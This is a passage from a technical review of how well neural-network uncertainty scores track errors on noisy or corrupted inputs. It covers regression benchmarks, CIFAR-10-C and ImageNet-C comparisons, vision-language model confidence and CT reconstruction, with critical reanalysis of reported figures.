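| Dropout | Confidence falls slightly | Little change | Large spread, little change |
| DropConnect | Confidence falls slightly | Little change | Large spread, little change |
| DUQ | Confidence falls slightly | Not tested | Not applicable |
| Flipout | Confidence falls clearly | Confidence falls | Mostly the mean changes |
| Ensemble | Confidence falls clearly | Largest fall | Spread grows |

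Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich call the calibration results inconclusive. On Two Moons, an ordinary network became badly miscalibrated as the stated noise increased, while DropConnect's ECE changed least. On Fashion-MNIST, the ensemble's ECE barely changed, although its confidence fell more than that of any other method. Its accuracy may have fallen by a similar amount, or the ensemble may have gone from overconfident to underconfident, which could leave the ECE unchanged because it measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The study gives only one test accuracy per method (88.3 percent for the ensemble, 85.9 for Flipout, 88.6 for the ordinary network), so it's unclear which happened.

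The paper is also inconsistent about Flipout. Its abstract says that ensembles and Flipout can model input uncertainty, but its list of contributions says that only ensembles are reliable, and only "to a certain extent". In the regression, Flipout's spread hardly changed with the stated noise. For the Two Moons networks trained on several noise levels, the text says that every method except Flipout became insensitive to the noise level, but the plot's caption says that every method except ensembles did. The evidence for Flipout is too weak to rate it as highly as ensembles.

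A more serious problem affects all the methods. In the set-up as described, the first input is the original data point, without noise. The second input is supposed to contain standard deviations, but it consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about half of them are negative. If the data stay clean, a larger σ doesn't make the label harder to predict, and a network does best to ignore the second input. Most of the networks learned to ignore it when they trained on five noise levels.

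The ensemble trained on a single noise level therefore loses confidence because the numbers in its second input are unfamiliar. This could still be a useful warning, but it isn't evidence that the ensemble learned how noise causes errors. Testing that would require giving it noisy data along with the correct noise level.

### Comparing the predicted noise with the injected noise

Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, checked whether uncertainty scores have the right size as well as the right direction. They used two problems. In the first, the network receives m and x and predicts y = mx. In the second, it predicts the sum of all the pixels in an artificial galaxy image of 32 by 32 pixels. They added Gaussian noise to either the input or the output, at three levels, and trained separate networks for each case.

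Noise in the input has to be converted into noise in the output before it can be compared with a score. For the line, an input error is multiplied by the slope, so σ_y = |m|σ_x. In the images, 1,024 independent pixel errors add up, which gives

σ_y = √1024 · σ_x = 32σ_x

Nevin and colleagues chose σ_x so that σ_y was always 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, with outputs between 0 and 2.

The experiments compared an ensemble of ten mean-and-variance networks with deep evidential regression, in which a single network outputs four numbers that describe a whole distribution of possible means and variances, so it needs only one pass. The predicted noise increased with the injected noise for both methods in every experiment. But the predicted amount was correct in only seven of the twelve ensemble experiments and two of the twelve evidential ones. Evidential regression mostly predicted too much noise at the low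 noise level and too little at the two higher levels. Both methods did worst on images with strong noise in the pixels.

These counts depend on a rather odd criterion. Nevin and colleagues call a method calibrated if its average prediction differs from the true value by no more than the standard deviation of its predictions. A method whose predictions vary a lot from input to input therefore passes more easily than a consistent one with the same average.

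The "true" value is also doubtful for the noisy images. At the highest noise level it is 0.1, but the ensemble's mean squared error on the validation images was 0.0047, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.069, and the typical error for evidential regression was 0.065. A network can learn what the galaxies look like and discount whatever doesn't fit, instead of adding up the noisy pixels. A score of about 0.07 would therefore have been an excellent error proxy here, but it would look like an underestimate when compared with 0.1.

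The theory in *DnNP* explains the difference. What matters for the prediction is how uncertain the true input remains after the noisy one has been observed. If the true inputs have variance Σ and the noise has variance Γ, and both are Gaussian, the remaining variance is

1 / (1/Σ + 1/Γ)

This is always smaller than Γ, and it is half of Γ when Σ and Γ are equal. *DeepUQ* multiplies the full noise by the slope, which is approximately right only when the noise is weak compared with the natural variation of the inputs.

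### Noise in the targets and errors in the prediction

With noise in the targets, a score can match the injected noise and still be a poor error proxy. A network that trains on many noisy targets can average the noise away and end up much closer to the truth than any single target. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, therefore use two separate tests. They work on networks that replace slow calculations in particle physics, and they know the noise-free answers. The tests are called pulls:

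t_syst = (prediction − noisy target) / σ_syst

t_stat = (prediction − noise-free value) / σ_stat

Here σ_syst is the predicted noise and σ_stat is the disagreement between different settings of the weights. Each pull should follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the pulls have a standard deviation of 2, the uncertainty estimate is half as large as it should be. If the targets have 5 percent noise and the network predicts the truth to within 1 percent, a predicted standard deviation of 5 percent is correct for the next noisy target but five times too large for the prediction's error relative to the truth.

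Bahl and colleagues report that Bayesian networks, ensembles and evidential regression all identified numerical noise that affected only one region of the data. They also point out that if every training value is shifted by the same amount, the model can't detect the shift, no matter how much it is trained.

Their analysis of the loss function helps to explain why predicted variances sometimes go wrong. During training, the pull of each example on the predicted mean is proportional to

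(predicted mean − target) / σ²

If two examples have the same error but predicted standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the one with the smaller standard deviation has 100 times as much influence on training. A network can therefore assign a large variance to inputs it predicts badly and then improve little on them. Nevin and colleagues reduced this imbalance by multiplying each example's loss by its predicted standard deviation, which lowers the ratio from 100 to 10. The imbalance could be one reason why the predicted-variance network restored some of Oala and colleagues' signals less accurately than the other networks. Training with a variance output doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. In Bahl and colleagues' tests, it gave more accurate predictions than training on squared error alone, both without noise and with 5 percent noise everywhere.

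### Noise that varies between inputs

The noise in *DeepUQ* has the same strength for every input, so a network that always gave the same correct noise estimate would pass. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) uses a harder test, the curve y = x³. The training inputs run from −4 to 4, but the targets are noisy only between −2 and 2, where the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 20. The method's estimate closely followed the true noise, and its uncertainty also increased outside the training range. Following the noise across inputs is better evidence than matching it on average, because the estimate has to distinguish the inputs with noisy targets from the rest.

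How large the score should be also depends on what the model receives. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) uses an artificial problem that makes this exact:

Y = X sin X + XZ + ε

Z and ε are independent random numbers with standard deviation 0.3. If the model receives only X, the variance of Y is 0.09x² + 0.09. If it also receives Z, the variance is 0.09. At x = 10, losing the measurement Z raises the correct variance from 0.09 to 9.09, about a hundredfold, and more training data would not reduce it.

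Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich's regression has the same form without Z, so its targets are much noisier at large x. Their score, the spread of the predicted means, isn't designed to include that noise. A predicted variance does include it, but an ordinary one combines input noise with output noise, as *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (2021) points out. Someone deciding whether to buy a better sensor would need the two separately. The paper addresses this by treating the true input as an unknown quantity in the model, as does *DnNP*.

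### Unseen noise and larger models

Most of these experiments reveal little about noise that first appears after training. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It adds a second network to an existing model and computes the uncertainty from the input and the model's prediction. The test adds Gaussian noise at seven levels, from 0.01 to 0.5, to inputs that range from 0 to 1. The average uncertainty rose with the noise. It rose only slightly less when the second network received the noisy input with the prediction for the clean one, so the uncertainty score was responding to the input itself. But these averages don't show whether predictions with higher uncertainty have larger errors within each noise level.

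It is also unclear how far these results apply to large models. In *DeepUQ*, the ensemble's scores were already less accurate for small noisy images than for a straight line, and Nevin and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to real data. They tested only Gaussian noise of constant strength. Their method of checking a score also needs a known formula that turns input noise into output noise. A photograph classifier has no such formula, so researchers have to corrupt labelled photographs and compare the scores with the classifier's mistakes.

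## Tests on artificially corrupted images

Much of the evidence on uncertainty estimates for noisy photographs comes from two public datasets of corrupted images, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made each one by using programs to add noise, blur, weather effects or processing faults to the test images of an existing dataset.

CIFAR-10-C corrupts a test set of 10,000 small photographs. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) lists its 19 corruptions in four families: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), five kinds of blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness and spatter) and digital faults (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression and saturation). Each corruption has five severities, which gives 95 corrupted copies of the test set. ImageNet-C does the same for larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Studies use 15, 16 or 19 of the corruptions,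 so their averages are not quite comparable.

### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on artificially corrupted images, using 16 types of corruption at five severities. They hoped calibration would remain steady as accuracy fell, so that users could still rely on the stated confidence.

"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (2019) tested seven methods. The first was a plain network, with its softmax output taken as its confidence. The second, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax step, with T fitted on clean held-out images. With two classes whose raw outputs differ by 4, the confidence is 0.98, and T = 2 lowers it to 0.88. The other five methods were Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and versions of dropout and mean-field inference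 applied only to the network's last layer. The ImageNet tests left out full mean-field inference because it was too hard to train.

The table gives two percentiles of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 corrupted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions have an ECE above the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
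|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Mean-field | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer mean-field | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Every method became less well calibrated as the corruption grew more severe. Ensembles held up best, but their advantage came mostly from the badly corrupted images. Dropout matched the ensemble at the CIFAR-10 median and was slightly better at the 25th percentile on both datasets (0.021 against 0.031, and 0.017 against 0.022).

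Temperature scaling removes most of the plain network's miscalibration on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images but much less of it on heavily corrupted ones. This is expected, because the temperature T is a single constant that corrects the network's overconfidence on clean images and does not change with the amount of noise in the input.

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer methods barely improve on the plain network. This may be because they add randomness only after the earlier layers have processed the corrupted image. If those layers extract convincing cat features from a noisy image of a frog, the network will still predict "cat" after small changes in the last layer.

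A lower ECE did not always mean better probabilities. On ImageNet, dropout had a much lower ECE than the plain network but a slightly worse Brier score at the 75th percentile, 0.922 against 0.914. The ensemble scored 0.835. Lower Brier scores are better, and these are summed over the classes, not averaged.

The ensemble's advantage does not seem to come mainly from its size, although an ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, and neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. The enlarged networks were still smaller than the ensemble, so this test does not fully rule out an effect of size. Five members were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit.

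The ranking of methods also depends on the data. Mean-field inference was the least accurate method on clean handwritten digits, but it did much better than all the others when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. The clearest exception to the ensemble's success came from advertising data, where the task is to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement, using 13 numbers and 26 categories such as codes for the site or the device. To imitate noise, Ovadia and colleagues gave each category a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one, much as impulse noise overwrites pixels.

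At the 75th percentile, dropout had an ECE of 0.116 on this data, the plain network 0.135 and the ensemble 0.141. Temperature scaling, which was fitted on clean data, made the plain network's calibration worse, raising its ECE to 0.149. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most noise levels, but dropout did better when more than 60 percent of the categories were random. The ensemble's resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a method separates likely clicks from unlikely ones, fell fastest.

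*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, concludes from Ovadia and colleagues' results that confidence no longer works as a proxy for accuracy under severe corruption. The ECE is not enough to support that conclusion, because badly calibrated confidence can still be lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. Ovadia and colleagues' tables include the Brier score, log-likelihood and ECE but not the AUROC for detecting errors, so they don't show whether confidence still distinguished right predictions from wrong ones.

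### Reruns and a collapse under Gaussian noise

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls the 2019 study the canonical demonstration that ensembles degrade the least. Later work has mostly agreed. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test at severity 5 with a different network and only four ensemble members, and closely reproduced the original results for the plain network, dropout and the ensemble.

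*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) tested methods on the harder CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes. At severity 2, an ensemble had 57.5 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.075, while dropout had 53.8 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.131. The ensemble also beat the paper's new Bayesian method at every severity. A single network with temperature scaling had a better log-likelihood than the new method at every severity, and a better one than dropout at severity 2. In the 2019 study, dropout had a better log-likelihood than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling needs only one pass, so how it ranks matters when computing power is limited.

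Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, looked at Gaussian noise by itself. Their method resembles dropout, but instead of switching units off it lets each unit choose at random between two activation functions on every pass. They compared it with dropout and an ensemble of five on CIFAR-10-C:

| Severity | Dropout accuracy | Dropout ECE | Ensemble accuracy | Ensemble ECE | Switching accuracy | Switching ECE |
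|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.5% | 0.011 | 94.9% | 0.009 | 94.6% | 0.009 |
| 1 | 83.0% | 0.015 | 85.0% | 0.042 | 84.0% | 0.040 |
| 3 | 43.9% | 0.184 | 43.0% | 0.276 | 43.1% | 0.202 |
| 5 | 17.2% | 0.263 | 15.9% | 0.266 | 17.0% | 0.162 |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10 percent accuracy, so all three methods are close to useless as classifiers at severity 5. The ensemble's ECE is slightly lower there than at severity 3. If the ensemble is overconfident at every confidence level, as networks on noisy images usually are, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. That would put its average confidence at about 71 percent at severity 3 and 42 percent at severity 5. Confidence did fall as the noise increased, but much too slowly between severities 1 and 3. Between severities 3 and 5 it fell about as fast as accuracy, so the gap stayed nearly the same.

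The methods look worse when judged by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. A classifier that ignores the image and gives every class 10 percent scores 2.30. At severity 5, the ensemble scored 4.01, dropout 3.55 and the switching method 2.98, all worse than that baseline. At severity 3, the ensemble was still slightly better than the baseline, at 2.21.

These figures also differ from the usual ranking, because dropout was better calibrated than the ensemble at severities 1 and 3 and slightly more accurate at 3 and 5. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues suggest that training with dropout makes a network less sensitive to heavy noise. That is possible, but the table has no error bars, and the small differences at severity 5 may be due to chance.

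Two more rows in the same comparison look wrong. At severity 1, averaging a plain network's predictions over random crops and flips gave 29 percent accuracy, and a Bayesian treatment of the last layer gave 28 percent. Both methods use an ordinary network that reaches about 94 percent on clean images, and an ensemble of five such networks reached 85 percent on the same noisy images. Neither method should change the predictions nearly enough to explain the difference, so a mistake in preparing the images seems more likely. The ensemble and dropout figures look plausible, but they need an independent rerun before anyone relies on the ranking of the methods.

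### What averages over corruptions hide

The ensemble's ECE of about 0.27 under Gaussian noise is more than twice the 75th percentile that Ovadia and colleagues found for ensembles over all corruptions. Part of the gap may come from the different networks used in the two studies. But both results can be right, because a summary over many corruptions includes many that barely affect a classifier.

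*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* describes the standard practice, which is to average each measure over all 19 corruption types at a given severity. The purpose is to show the effect of strength without the peculiarities of single corruptions. Suppose, however, that a classifier has an ECE of 0.27 on each of the four noise types and 0.05 on each of the other fifteen. The average is 0.096, which most readers would take as moderate miscalibration everywhere. Someone whose camera produces noise would get nearly three times that. A percentile has a similar blind spot, since the 75th percentile says nothing about how bad the worst quarter is. (Ovadia and colleagues' plots do show the extremes.)

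*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports ImageNet-C results separately for each corruption, and they vary greatly from one corruption to another. It uses conformal prediction to give each image a set of possible labels, and calibrates the threshold for including a label on clean images.

| Corruption | Severity | Sets with the correct label | Mean number of labels | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
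| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 1.35 | 6.3% |
| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 1.36 | 10.3% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 1.30 | 17.1% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 0.32 | 75.7% |

At severity 5, coverage averages 40 percent across the two corruptions, but neither one's coverage is close to that average. Severity levels also aren't comparable across corruptions, since the table shows that brightness at level 5 does less damage than contrast at level 3.

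Set size fails as an uncertainty score here. The sets shrink from 1.30 labels to 0.32 on average as low contrast makes the classifier nearly useless, although people usually read a small set as a sign of certainty. They shrink because often no label passes the threshold, which leaves the set empty. Treating an empty set as a warning would flag three quarters of the low-contrast pictures, which is useful, but most of the remaining sets are still wrong. Of all sets, 24.3 percent are non-empty and 5.3 percent contain the correct label, so at most 22 percent of the non-empty sets are right.

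### Detecting noise without detecting errors

In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) describe an uncertainty score that can detect noisy images even when the model can't classify them. They trained three networks on clean handwritten digits and treated every weighted average of the three predictions as a possible answer. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among these answers. For example, with two classes, if one network gives the first class 90 percent and another gives it 10 percent, the possible answers include an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The lowest entropy is 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53 bits.

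Caprio and colleagues then added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to 2,000 test digits, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 47.9 percent, compared with 98 percent on the full clean test set. The score still separated the noisy digits from their clean originals with an AUROC of 0.934, but this does not measure how well it separates wrong predictions from right ones. About half the flagged digits will still have the correct label. Flagging noisy pictures may be enough if they are rare. If a camera makes every picture noisy, the user needs to know which predictions are correct, and they did not test whether the score shows this.

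A Bayesian model in the same experiment kept an accuracy of 90.3 percent on the noisy digits, and its uncertainty score separated noisy from clean digits with an AUROC of only 0.788. It was a worse noise detector, but because most of its answers were right, a strong rise in uncertainty would mostly have cast doubt on correct answers.

Uncertainty estimates detect noise less reliably in CIFAR-10 photographs than in images of digits. *Position* (2026) mixed clean CIFAR-10 photographs with versions that had Gaussian noise and found that the epistemic uncertainty of a deep ensemble separated them only weakly, even at higher severities. The paper explains that a score can be high because an image is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar, and that these cases can't be distinguished from the score alone. Clean digits are rarely ambiguous, but some clean photographs of 32 by 32 pixels are hard for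 anyone to recognize, so their scores overlap with those of noisy photographs.

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, explain with a simulation why disagreement can be good at recognizing changed inputs and poor at finding mistakes. Their starting point is an identity for ensembles:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

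If every ensemble member gives two classes 50 percent each, the disagreement between members is zero, and only the full entropy reflects that the ensemble will be wrong half the time.

In the simulation, each member of an ensemble outputs the correct answer plus two errors, one from ambiguity that all members share and one of its own. The member's own error has a larger standard deviation in shifted cases than in ordinary ones. Reviewers can check 10 percent of the cases. Across 40 settings, ranking the cases by disagreement among members caught a share of the errors 13 to 65 percentage points lower than ranking them by entropy did.

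Adding members makes it easier to tell shifted cases from ordinary ones, because the spread of 30 outputs is a better estimate than the spread of three. But it also averages the private errors away, and then the shift no longer causes many mistakes. For M members that average their raw outputs, Bernardino and Aparicio prove that the error probabilities of a shifted and an ordinary case with the same average output differ by at most

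0.23 (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²)

With s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9, this is 22 percentage points for three members and 2.2 points for 30.

The simulation uses no images, and its shift affects only the errors private to each ensemble member. Noise in a photograph reaches every member at once and causes shared errors, which the simulation leaves out. Knowing that a photograph is noisy would therefore be more useful for predicting mistakes than the formula suggests, but it would not show which of two equally noisy photographs the ensemble has misread.

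### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are two simple ways to measure its confidence. The stated confidence is a number that the user asks the model to include in its answer. The internal confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the answer, and computing it requires access to the model's probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 has an internal confidence of 0.8.

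*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested the stated confidence of three now-old models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The test used 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 that required counting, with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression applied to the images at five severities. All three models were overconfident, with most confidences between 80 and 100 percent. As severity rose, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the ECE grew. For example, when asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly named an ear tag with 95 percent confidence. At noise severity 2, it answered that there was nothing unusual, also with 95 percent confidence.

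On the easy questions, Gaussian noise clearly raised the expected calibration error of Claude and Gemini, while blur and compression had little effect. The models also seemed to detect noise less often than blur. They sometimes described noisy photographs as pointillist paintings, and they declined to answer more often when images were blurred. In most conditions, their 95 percent intervals for counts contained the right number less than a quarter of the time, even though their best guesses were often close.

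The samples are small for drawing conclusions about single conditions. With 36 questions, an accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show some ECE by chance. Borszukovszki and colleagues checked more than 3,700 answers by hand, but these all come from the same 78 questions. Refusals also complicate the comparison. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE, but it also refused the hard questions most often, and refused questions don't count towards the ECE. Declining to answer a question about an unreadable picture is sensible, but it means GPT-4 Vision's ECE comes from an easier set of pictures.

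The study could not measure internal confidence because the companies behind these three models did not give access to token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models with public weights, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models had to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous corrupted the photographs in six ways that imitate phone camera faults, at three severities.

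Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, whatever the accuracy. SmolVLM almost never gave a confidence value. The table gives the AUROC for detecting Qwen2-VL's errors, with the number of errors calculated from the accuracy.

| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Glare, severity 3 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
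| Shrunk and enlarged, severity 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, severity 2 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light, severity 3 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Ferdous calls the difference between internal and stated confidence statistically robust in four conditions, including clean images. But the model made only one error on clean images, so the AUROC only shows where that answer ranked, and its narrow confidence interval is misleading. The conditions with 8 or 13 errors are better evidence. In those conditions too, internal confidence detects most errors, while stated confidence detects few.

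Neither stated nor internal confidence was reliable under severe low light. When Ferdous reduced the brightness to 15 percent and added Gaussian noise, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its internal confidence by only 0.06. SmolVLM's accuracy fell to 42 percent, and the AUROC of its internal confidence was 0.54, no better than chance.

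Qwen2-VL was right on 99 percent of clean images but stated about 90 percent confidence, so temperature scaling raised its confidence. This nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) in most conditions. Under severe low light, however, the model was already far too confident, and the same correction increased the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, compared three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same task: the 2-billion-parameter model, a compressed copy that stores each weight in 4 bits, and a compressed 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over all conditions, the AUROC was 0.95, 0.80 and 0.98 for internal confidence, and 0.56, 0.61 and 0.69 for stated confidence. Compression lowered the small model's accuracy by less than two points but made it considerably worse at flagging errors, which a user who checks only accuracy would miss. In the uncompressed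 small model, stated confidence had a lower ECE than internal confidence (0.011 against 0.053), although it hardly separated right from wrong answers.

In the same study, Ferdous also tested a fixed confidence threshold, which few other studies do. The threshold was set so that the model would answer questions about 90 percent of the clean pictures, and it stayed the same for the corrupted ones. Under severe low light, the larger model answered only 39 percent of the questions and got all of those right. Under severe glare, the compressed small model answered 65 percent, and 18 percent of those answers were wrong. A fixed threshold can therefore still work on corrupted pictures if the confidence score is good enough, though the test covered only 100 pictures of food.

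The two papers report very different accuracy for the uncompressed 2-billion-parameter model under severe low light, 22 percent in the first and 60 percent in the second, even though they used the same dataset and corruption settings. The prompts may have differed, and the second paper's scoring was more careful to accept correct answers in an unexpected format. The sharp drop in accuracy under low light, which is the first paper's main warning, may therefore be partly due to its prompts or scoring.

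Internal confidence also looks less dependable on another task. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B 2,000 questions about photographs and found an average internal confidence of 0.999 but an accuracy of 55.6 percent. The paper concludes that the confidence carries no information for this task. An AUROC would be a fairer check, because confidences this high can still differ in the fourth decimal place and rank correct answers above wrong ones. A fixed threshold such as 0.9, however, would accept every answer. The paper suggests that short answers may be part of the cause, since the probability of a one-word reply easily approaches 1.

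### More recent models

Larger commercial models can also stay confident when corrupted input makes them less accurate. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupted one or more types of input to each model. With two types corrupted, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 70.5 percent, while its average confidence fell only from 99.7 to 98.5 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step first made the overconfidence worse. Six of the eight models with available token probabilities then had confidence at or near 100 percent at every level of corruption.

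*Believing Is Seeing* (November 2026) applied blur and noise to pictures and measured how often answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon followed the picture when it contradicted normal expectations. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 92.0 percent with the undamaged picture, 87.9 percent with the strongest noise and 84.2 percent with the strongest blur. The experiment did not record confidence, but its results suggest that moderate noise now causes fewer errors than it did for the models of 2024, so a test of current models' uncertainty scores would need stronger damage to produce enough mistakes.

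*Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured recent models' stated confidence on images with lost detail rather than noise. It selected questions that a model answered correctly from enlarged sections of a photograph but not from the whole photograph, most likely because the relevant detail had become too small. Claude and Gemini models both declined to answer in about half of these cases. Claude Haiku gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 70 or more in 9 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet in 5 percent, compared with 48 percent for Gemini Flash-Lite and 43 percent for Gemini Flash. Neither Gemini model gave a wrong answer with a confidence below 70.

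The format of the question seems to matter as much as the model. When asked to read a printed code that was too small, the Gemini models claimed to have read it, or gave a high confidence, at most 14 percent of the time. *Know When to Zoom* attributes the difference from the other questions to their multiple-choice format, which always offers a plausible guess. A current model's stated confidence can therefore be a useful warning in one application and worthless in another. Neither of the two November studies shows how it changes as random noise gets stronger.

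### Photographs taken in bad conditions

Ovadia and colleagues, Sarhangzadeh and colleagues, Borszukovszki and colleagues, and Ferdous all used software to corrupt good photographs. Ferdous lists this as a limitation, since a darkened daylight picture differs from a photograph taken in the dark. At night the light comes from lamps and headlights, and the camera keeps its shutter open longer, so moving objects blur. The camera's software then smooths and compresses the picture, which turns independent specks of noise into blotches. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but a program that works on a flat photograph has no information about distance.

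Real conditions also combine several kinds of damage, whereas CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C mostly apply one at a time. Of Ferdous's six kinds of damage, only low light combined two, reduced brightness and added noise, and it was the only one under which both confidence signals failed. The extreme darkness alone may explain this. But a score that stays reliable under noise or darkness alone could still fail when they occur together, and tests with single corruptions would not detect that failure.

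Artificial corruption is useful in experiments because it leaves the scene unchanged, so any change in the score must come from the damage to the image. In a snowstorm, however, a driving system receives poor images of unfamiliar scenes, where lane markings disappear and pedestrians wear hoods and heavy coats. Tests with artificial corruption can't show how the score responds to both changes together. An ensemble might become suitably uncertain because the scene is strange, even if the noise alone would not have had that effect. Or its members might agree on a wrong answer because snow has hidden the one feature that would have made them disagree.

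Real night or winter photographs are harder to label than artificially corrupted ones. CIFAR-10-C takes each label from the undamaged original, so even a picture that nobody could recognize has one. To label a pedestrian in a real night photograph, a person has to find the pedestrian in the dark picture itself or in a matching picture taken by day. Pictures that the person can't label tend to drop out of the test, and those are the ones that should get the highest uncertainty scores. A benchmark of natural photographs could therefore make a score look more reliable than it is in the worst conditions, unless its makers record the same scene with a second sensor that works in the dark.

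## Tests in medical image reconstruction and segmentation

Oala and colleagues compared three uncertainty scores (interval width, dropout spread and predicted standard deviation) with the true error at every pixel in a CT experiment with a missing 30-degree wedge of X-ray angles. They trained the repair network on 2,036 images from eight patients, validated it on 214 images from a ninth and tested it on 330 images from a tenth. They compared the scores using their performance-weighted correlation, which is the correlation between score and error, divided by the mean squared error.

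| Score | Performance-weighted correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 2,211 ± 403 | 0.00074 ± 0.00007 |
| Dropout | 2,170 ± 513 | 0.00074 ± 0.00007 |
| Predicted variance | 190 ± 28 | 0.0067 ± 0.002 |

In their 2020 preprint, Oala and colleagues call intervals "improved error proxies", but their table doesn't establish an improvement over dropout. The interval score is better by 41, while the standard deviations between training runs are 403 and 513. Both scores are for the same repaired images, so they share some of that variation, and the lead could be more consistent than the standard deviations suggest. Checking this would require the difference in each run, which neither the preprint nor the journal article reports. The preprint gives these figures as averages over four runs, and the journal article gives them as averages over three. The standard deviations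 also cover only retraining, and one test patient isn't enough to estimate how much the result would vary between patients.

Predicted variance scores far lower, mostly because its network has a larger mean squared error. Multiplying each coefficient by the mean squared error roughly undoes the weighting and gives 1.64 for intervals, 1.61 for dropout and 1.27 for predicted variance. By this rough measure, predicted variance scores about a fifth lower than intervals.

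All three products exceed 1, so none of them can be a real correlation. They are this large because the researchers averaged the coefficient over images, and images with small errors dominate such an average. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 on each of two images with mean squared errors of 0.0001 and 0.00138, their coefficients are 5,000 and 362, and the first image supplies 93 percent of the total. The measure therefore mostly reflects the images that the network repaired best, where a radiologist least needs a warning.

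The predicted-variance network started from the ordinary network's weights and trained for another 400 rounds with the variance loss, so the extra training probably made its images worse. Other medical tasks don't show the same weakness. *Uncertainty estimation for reliable neural network-based radiotherapy dose modelling* compares three uncertainty scores on 6,713 treatment segments from 130 radiotherapy plans. The rank correlation between a segment's average uncertainty and its average error was 0.76 for predicted variance, 0.67 for an ensemble and 0.64 for dropout.

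The preprint describes the interval's width as an upper limit on the error, but this is certain only where the interval contains the correct value, as it did for 76 ± 6 percent of the CT pixels. As with the artificial signals, the intervals also gave some information about the direction of the error. The correct value was on the side of the prediction where the interval extended further 57 to 72 percent of the time.

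This CT test had no measurement noise, so it doesn't show whether intervals or the other two scores stay reliable when the measurements are noisy. For MRI, *Efficient Noise Calculation in Deep Learning-based MRI Reconstructions* estimates how much acquisition noise makes each voxel (a 3D pixel) vary. It uses the slopes of the network's output without calculating all of them. The resulting variance measures how much the image would change if the scanner repeated the measurement, so it can't reveal artefacts that would appear in every repetition, such as those from a missing wedge.

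### Salt-and-pepper noise and a foreign shape

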